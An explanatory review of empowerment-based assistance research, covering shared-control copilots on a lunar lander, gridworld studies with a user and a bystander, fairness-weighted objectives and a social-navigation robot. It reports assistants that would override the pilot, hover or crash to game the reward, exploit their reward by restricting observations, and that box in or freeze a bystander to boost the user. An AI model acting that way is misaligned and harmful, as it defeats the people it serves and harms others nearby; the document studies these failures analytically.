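In both of ESR's test tasks, the person and the assistant act separately. But on the lander, the copilot's action is the command that reaches the thrusters, which creates a problem for ESR's reward because of its formula.

Both networks that describe the present moment receive the assistant's action. If a copilot passes on every command unchanged, its action is identical to the pilot's, so the second network, which is supposed to predict the future without the pilot's command, receives that command anyway. The two predictions then agree, and the copilot gets no reward. A copilot that overrides the pilot could get more, because the rejected command would still contain information about where the pilot was trying to go.

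A designer could avoid this by leaving the copilot's action out of both networks, which the definition of effective empowerment allows. An obedient copilot would then earn a reward whenever the pilot's commands made a difference. But when Myers and colleagues tried this in the gridworld, it made learning worse, especially with more blocks. It is unclear whether it would be equally harmful on the lander.

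Landing is another difficulty because it takes away the pilot's freedom to fly elsewhere. A copilot trained on effective empowerment alone could therefore learn to hover, as some AvE copilots did. Myers and colleagues warn more generally that empowerment may conflict with goals that limit a person's other options. They give the example of a family that decides to have a child and can then travel to fewer places on holiday.

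The unknown constant in ESR's reward could make this better or worse. Myers and colleagues point out that adding the same number to every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best. This is true if every game lasts equally long, but a lander game ends when the craft lands or crashes. A positive constant would give the copilot another reason to hover, and a negative one would give it a reason to end the game quickly, even by crashing.

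ESR needs to observe the person's actions, which Myers and colleagues list as a main limitation, but a copilot on the lander already receives every key press. Unlike the AvE copilot, ESR would not need to simulate random futures from each state. Its other stated limitations would remain. The assistant has to learn by trial and error while acting with the person. The method also assumes that both have the same information about the state, but a drone operator looking through a camera sees much less than the drone's sensors record. Myers and colleagues also warn that an assistant able to restrict its own observations could exploit the reward.

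No real person used ESR in these experiments, which is their most basic limitation. The program that imitated human cooks may reproduce typical moves, but it can't become annoyed, adapt to the assistant or change its mind about what to cook.

### Later uses of the idea

Later researchers have used effective empowerment without repeating the comparison between ESR and AvE. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) adopted the definition to study small gridworlds with more than one simulated person. The researchers estimated influence by sampling outcomes over three steps instead of using ESR's networks. Each person's first action was chosen uniformly at random, and everyone moved randomly after that. This is easier to calculate, but it no longer measures the influence of what people actually do, as the new definition was meant to.

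Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, tested a related idea with real people, but in programming. Their assistant suggests code that is easy to predict from what the programmer has already written, and stops where the next part becomes hard to predict. They reason that typing predictable code gives the programmer little influence over the finished program, so the assistant should write that code and leave the real decisions to the programmer.

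Of 18 participants, 78% preferred this assistant to a baseline. They also accepted its suggestions 31% more often, and it made 38% fewer suggestions. The reported p-value of 0.015 for the preference matches a one-sided test of 14 people out of 18, and a two-sided test would give about 0.03. The result gives some support to the idea that an assistant should leave important choices to the person. But the method learns from recorded text and uses none of ESR's three networks. A programmer can also reject a bad suggestion before it has any effect, while a pilot can respond only after the copilot has fired the wrong thruster.

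## When a second person is present

Every experiment so far had one person to help. Homes and streets have more people, and an assistant that widens one person's options can narrow someone else's. Yang and colleagues studied this in gridworlds with two simulated people, a user and a bystander. They trained an assistant to raise only the user's effective empowerment (the influence of the user's actions on later states), and this often reduced the bystander's control.

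The work began with caregiving. A conference abstract, *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), notes that a carer may want to improve someone's general autonomy instead of helping with one task, but that relatives and other carers are often present too. In November 2025 the same three researchers posted a full paper, *When Empowerment Disempowers*, which they later revised and retitled *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. The two versions simulate people and choose layouts differently, which affects how far their results generalize.

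### Two people and some boxes

The environments extend Du and colleagues' gridworld. Boxes and walls block both people, and the assistant can move the boxes. In the basic task, each person earns a point for reaching their goal cell, and a new goal then appears elsewhere. One person's points never depend on the other's. The assistant sees neither person's goal. It trains for 1.25 million steps in 50-step episodes.

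In the first version, both people learned to reach their goals while the assistant moved at random. Yang and colleagues then froze the people's behaviour and trained the assistant. In the revised version, both people follow A*, a standard method for finding the shortest path. In both versions, the people can't learn from being blocked repeatedly, and they can't ask the assistant to move a box, though most real people would. The researchers accept this as a simplification.

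The revised paper measures the bystander's loss against a reference assistant, such as one that moves at random. It adds up the bystander's empowerment over an episode with each assistant, giving later steps slightly less weight, then subtracts the trained assistant's total from the reference's. If a bystander has 1 bit of empowerment at each of 50 steps with the reference assistant, the total is about 40. If the trained assistant shuts them in after ten steps, the total is about 10, so the loss is about 30.

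A random assistant also sometimes pushes boxes into people's way. In the revised paper's layouts, the bystander's path starts clear and would stay clear if the assistant did nothing, so the loss could well be larger when compared with an inactive assistant.

The empowerment estimate simulates futures in which the assistant, like the people, moves at random. An assistant that intends to stay in a doorway lowers the bystander's score less than a box left there, because the assistant may move away in the simulated futures. The results therefore mainly show how the assistant has rearranged the room, and they probably understate the harm when it blocks people with its own body.

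### How one box shuts the bystander in

In one of the hand-designed layouts, the assistant walks around the grid and can push or pull any box next to it. The bystander loses control like this:

1. The user starts trapped in a corner, with the assistant in the way. The bystander is in a hallway that only one person can pass through at a time.
2. The assistant pushes a box to the right. This lets the user out, and the user's empowerment rises.
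3. The box now blocks the hallway, so the bystander can't leave.
4. The assistant could pull the box back but never does, because the bystander's empowerment is not part of its reward.

Yang and colleagues point out that the user would have gained just as much if the assistant had stepped aside without touching the box.

In an invented version with numbers, each person chooses equally often among five actions (four directions and staying put), and the measure covers one step ahead. The hallway is a single cell with one exit, so only one of the bystander's actions changes anything, which gives the bystander 0.72 bits. With the box in the exit, the bystander has 0 bits. If stepping aside and pushing the box each open one side of the user's corner, the user gets 0.72 bits either way. The assistant's reward is therefore the same for both actions, and chance in its training determines whether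 the bystander stays free.

### Restricting the assistant

Yang and colleagues gave the assistant four sets of abilities and studied an example layout for each:

| Assistant's abilities | Result |
|---|---|
| Walks, pushes and pulls adjacent boxes | The user gains control and the bystander loses it |
| Walks, only pushes adjacent boxes | The user gains less, but the bystander loses about as much |
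| Has no body, moves any box to an adjacent open cell | The bystander loses control |
| Has no body, moves any box, can freeze the bystander for four steps | The bystander loses control, and the assistant freezes them more often as training goes on |

The first version tested four objectives meant to increase the user's empowerment or choices without using the user's goal. The bystander's loss was statistically significant for all four in every example.

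The second row shows that limiting what an assistant can do doesn't necessarily make it safe. Without the ability to pull, the assistant was less useful to the user but about as harmful to the bystander, and some of its mistakes became permanent because it couldn't pull a box back out of a corner.

Freezing is the most striking result because the reward has no term for the bystander. The more the assistant froze the bystander, the more control the user had and the less the bystander had. Freezing probably helps the user by removing uncertainty about where the bystander will move. If the bystander might step into the cell that the user is about to enter, the result of the user's action is less predictable, which lowers the user's empowerment.

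### How common is the problem?

To test whether the positions of the people's goals caused the bystander to lose control, Yang and colleagues made 110 variations of a layout for the assistant that pushes and pulls. They moved the goals and a key that a person had to collect first, but kept the walls, boxes and starting positions the same. The bystander lost control in 106 of the variations. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway and stopped the assistant from pushing the box there.

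These 110 cases are good evidence that the harm does not require conflicting goals. They all use the same room, so they provide little evidence of how common the harm is in other rooms. That room is also well suited to producing the harm. According to the first version, the harm requires a bottleneck, such as the narrow hallway, and the user started in a trapped position to make the contrast as strong as possible.

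The revised paper partly answers this objection with program-generated layouts. The bystander lost control in 27% to 96% of them, depending on the assistant's abilities and objective. But the layouts are not a random sample of rooms. The generator starts the user in a cell with few open neighbours and places boxes in the cells around them. It then keeps the other boxes away from the bystander's shortest path and rejects any layout in which the bystander can't reach their goal. Every layout therefore begins with a user who has a lot to gain, a bystander who has something to lose, and boxes that must be moved for the user to get out. Rooms in which nobody starts trapped could give a much lower rate.

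The rate also counts cases without measuring their severity. The paper defines any drop in the bystander's total as a loss of control, so a bystander who can no longer leave a hallway counts the same as one with slightly less room to move.

With the layouts held fixed, the rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective, and more capable assistants did not always do more harm. Both findings suggest that the objective matters at least as much as the layout. The assistant whose objective was to make the user likely to reach their goal was told the goal. It is therefore closer to the oracle in Du and colleagues' experiment than to an assistant that has to infer the goal from the user's movements, so the comparison can't show how an assistant that infers goals would affect a bystander.

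Yang and colleagues also prove a theorem about when the bystander loses overall. It concerns actions that help the user but reduce the bystander's future empowerment by at least a certain amount, compared with the reference assistant. If the trained assistant chooses such actions often enough that the total loss exceeds the bystander's gains elsewhere, the bystander ends up worse off. The theorem does little more than add up losses and gains. It makes clear what has to go wrong, but a designer would already have to know those losses and gains to use it.

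### Training on both people's empowerment

The obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. The idea comes from *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (2020), which added a shared empowerment term to the rewards of cooperating programs so that they would respond to each other's actions.

Yang and colleagues tested the sum on the 106 variations in which the original assistant had harmed the bystander. In about half of them, the bystander now ended up with more empowerment than with a random assistant, by 2.08% on average. In the rest, the bystander had 0.59% less, a difference that could be due to chance. (The text puts the share that improved at 52%, but the appendix counts 51 layouts out of 106, which is 48%.)

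Across the 106 variations, the user earned significantly fewer points than with an assistant that helped only them, while the bystander earned significantly more. In the one layout that the researchers show in detail, both people still did better than with a random assistant. The conference abstract had described extensions of empowerment that help one person without harming another. The later results broadly support that claim, but the user gets less help.

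The hallway example shows where the cost comes from. Suppose now that pushing the box opens both sides of the user's corner, while stepping aside opens only one:

| Assistant's move | User (bits) | Bystander (bits) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the box into the hallway | 1.37 | 0 | 1.37 |
| Step aside | 0.72 | 0.72 | 1.44 |

An assistant that maximizes the sum of both people's empowerment steps aside, and the user loses almost half of the empowerment they could have had. A designer could give the bystander's empowerment a smaller weight, but in this example the assistant pushes the box as soon as the weight falls below 0.9. Yang and colleagues leave open how much the bystander's empowerment should count relative to the user's. They also doubt that the method would scale to many bystanders, because the assistant has to know what each of them can do.

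A plain sum has another weakness, which is that a large gain for one person can outweigh the total loss of control by another. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a different way of combining people's power:

P = −log2 (2^(−ξ·I₁) + 2^(−ξ·I₂) + …)

Here I₁, I₂, … are each person's power in bits, and ξ sets how much extra weight the formula gives to those with the least power. Suppose an assistant can give the user 3 bits and the bystander none, or give each of them 1 bit. The first option has the higher total, 3 bits to 2. With ξ at 1, however, P is −0.17 for the first option and 0 for the second, so the assistant would choose the equal split. If everyone starts at 1 bit, no gain for one other person can then justify reducing someone to 0, but gains for two people can if each ends up with more than 2 bits. With ξ at 3, even unlimited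 gains for seven people would not be enough.

Heitzig and Potham measure power by how reliably a person can achieve a wide range of possible goals, so their bits are not quite the same as those in the gridworld. Their paper is purely theoretical, and they concede that such a strong aversion to inequality may seem extreme. A wheelchair user might well find it extreme if the chair kept giving way to people who could easily walk around it.

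### From boxes to vehicles

The lander experiments involve only the pilot, so none of this affects their results. Wheelchairs, cars and drones operate near other people, but none of the experiments described here tested an empowerment copilot on one of them with a bystander present. Any conclusion about piloting near other people is therefore inferred from gridworlds.

The nearest evidence comes from a robot that nobody pilots. Van der Heiden, Mirus and van Hoof (2020), in *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated robot to drive to its own goal through five simulated pedestrians. Its reward combined progress and safety with an estimate of the pedestrians' empowerment, which falls when the robot gets in their way. They compared it with SARL, a strong existing navigation method, and with a robot that the pedestrians could not see:

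| Robot | Robot's travel time | Pedestrians' travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 10.9 s | 9.1 s |
| SARL | 10.6 s | 10.7 s |
| Invisible | 11.5 s | 9.1 s |

SARL had learned that people would get out of its way. With the empowerment robot, pedestrians walked as fast as they did when they could not see a robot, and the robot needed only 3% more time than SARL. In one example, it waited while people passed. Thirty people also controlled a pedestrian in a simulator, and they rated the empowerment robot highest for social behaviour.

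Consideration for bystanders added little to the robot's travel time, probably because a short wait was usually enough to let people through. In the gridworld, by contrast, a box always takes up space and stays where it is left. A wheelchair with a copilot is more like the robot, because it blocks a doorway only until it moves on. But the robot in van der Heiden and colleagues' study had no pilot whose control could suffer. They weighed the pedestrians' freedom against the robot's travel time, which is easier than weighing it against another person's freedom.

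A wheelchair copilot rewarded only for its occupant's empowerment would be rewarded for keeping to the middle of a corridor, where the occupant can turn either way, but not for leaving room for someone coming in the opposite direction. If the occupant saw that person and steered to the side, a copilot using the override rule from the lander might reject the command, because moving up against a wall leaves the occupant fewer places to go. The occupant's courtesy would then not protect the other person unless the designer also rewarded the copilot for leaving other people room. A penalty for collisions would not be enough, since a wheelchair can block a corridor without touching anyone.
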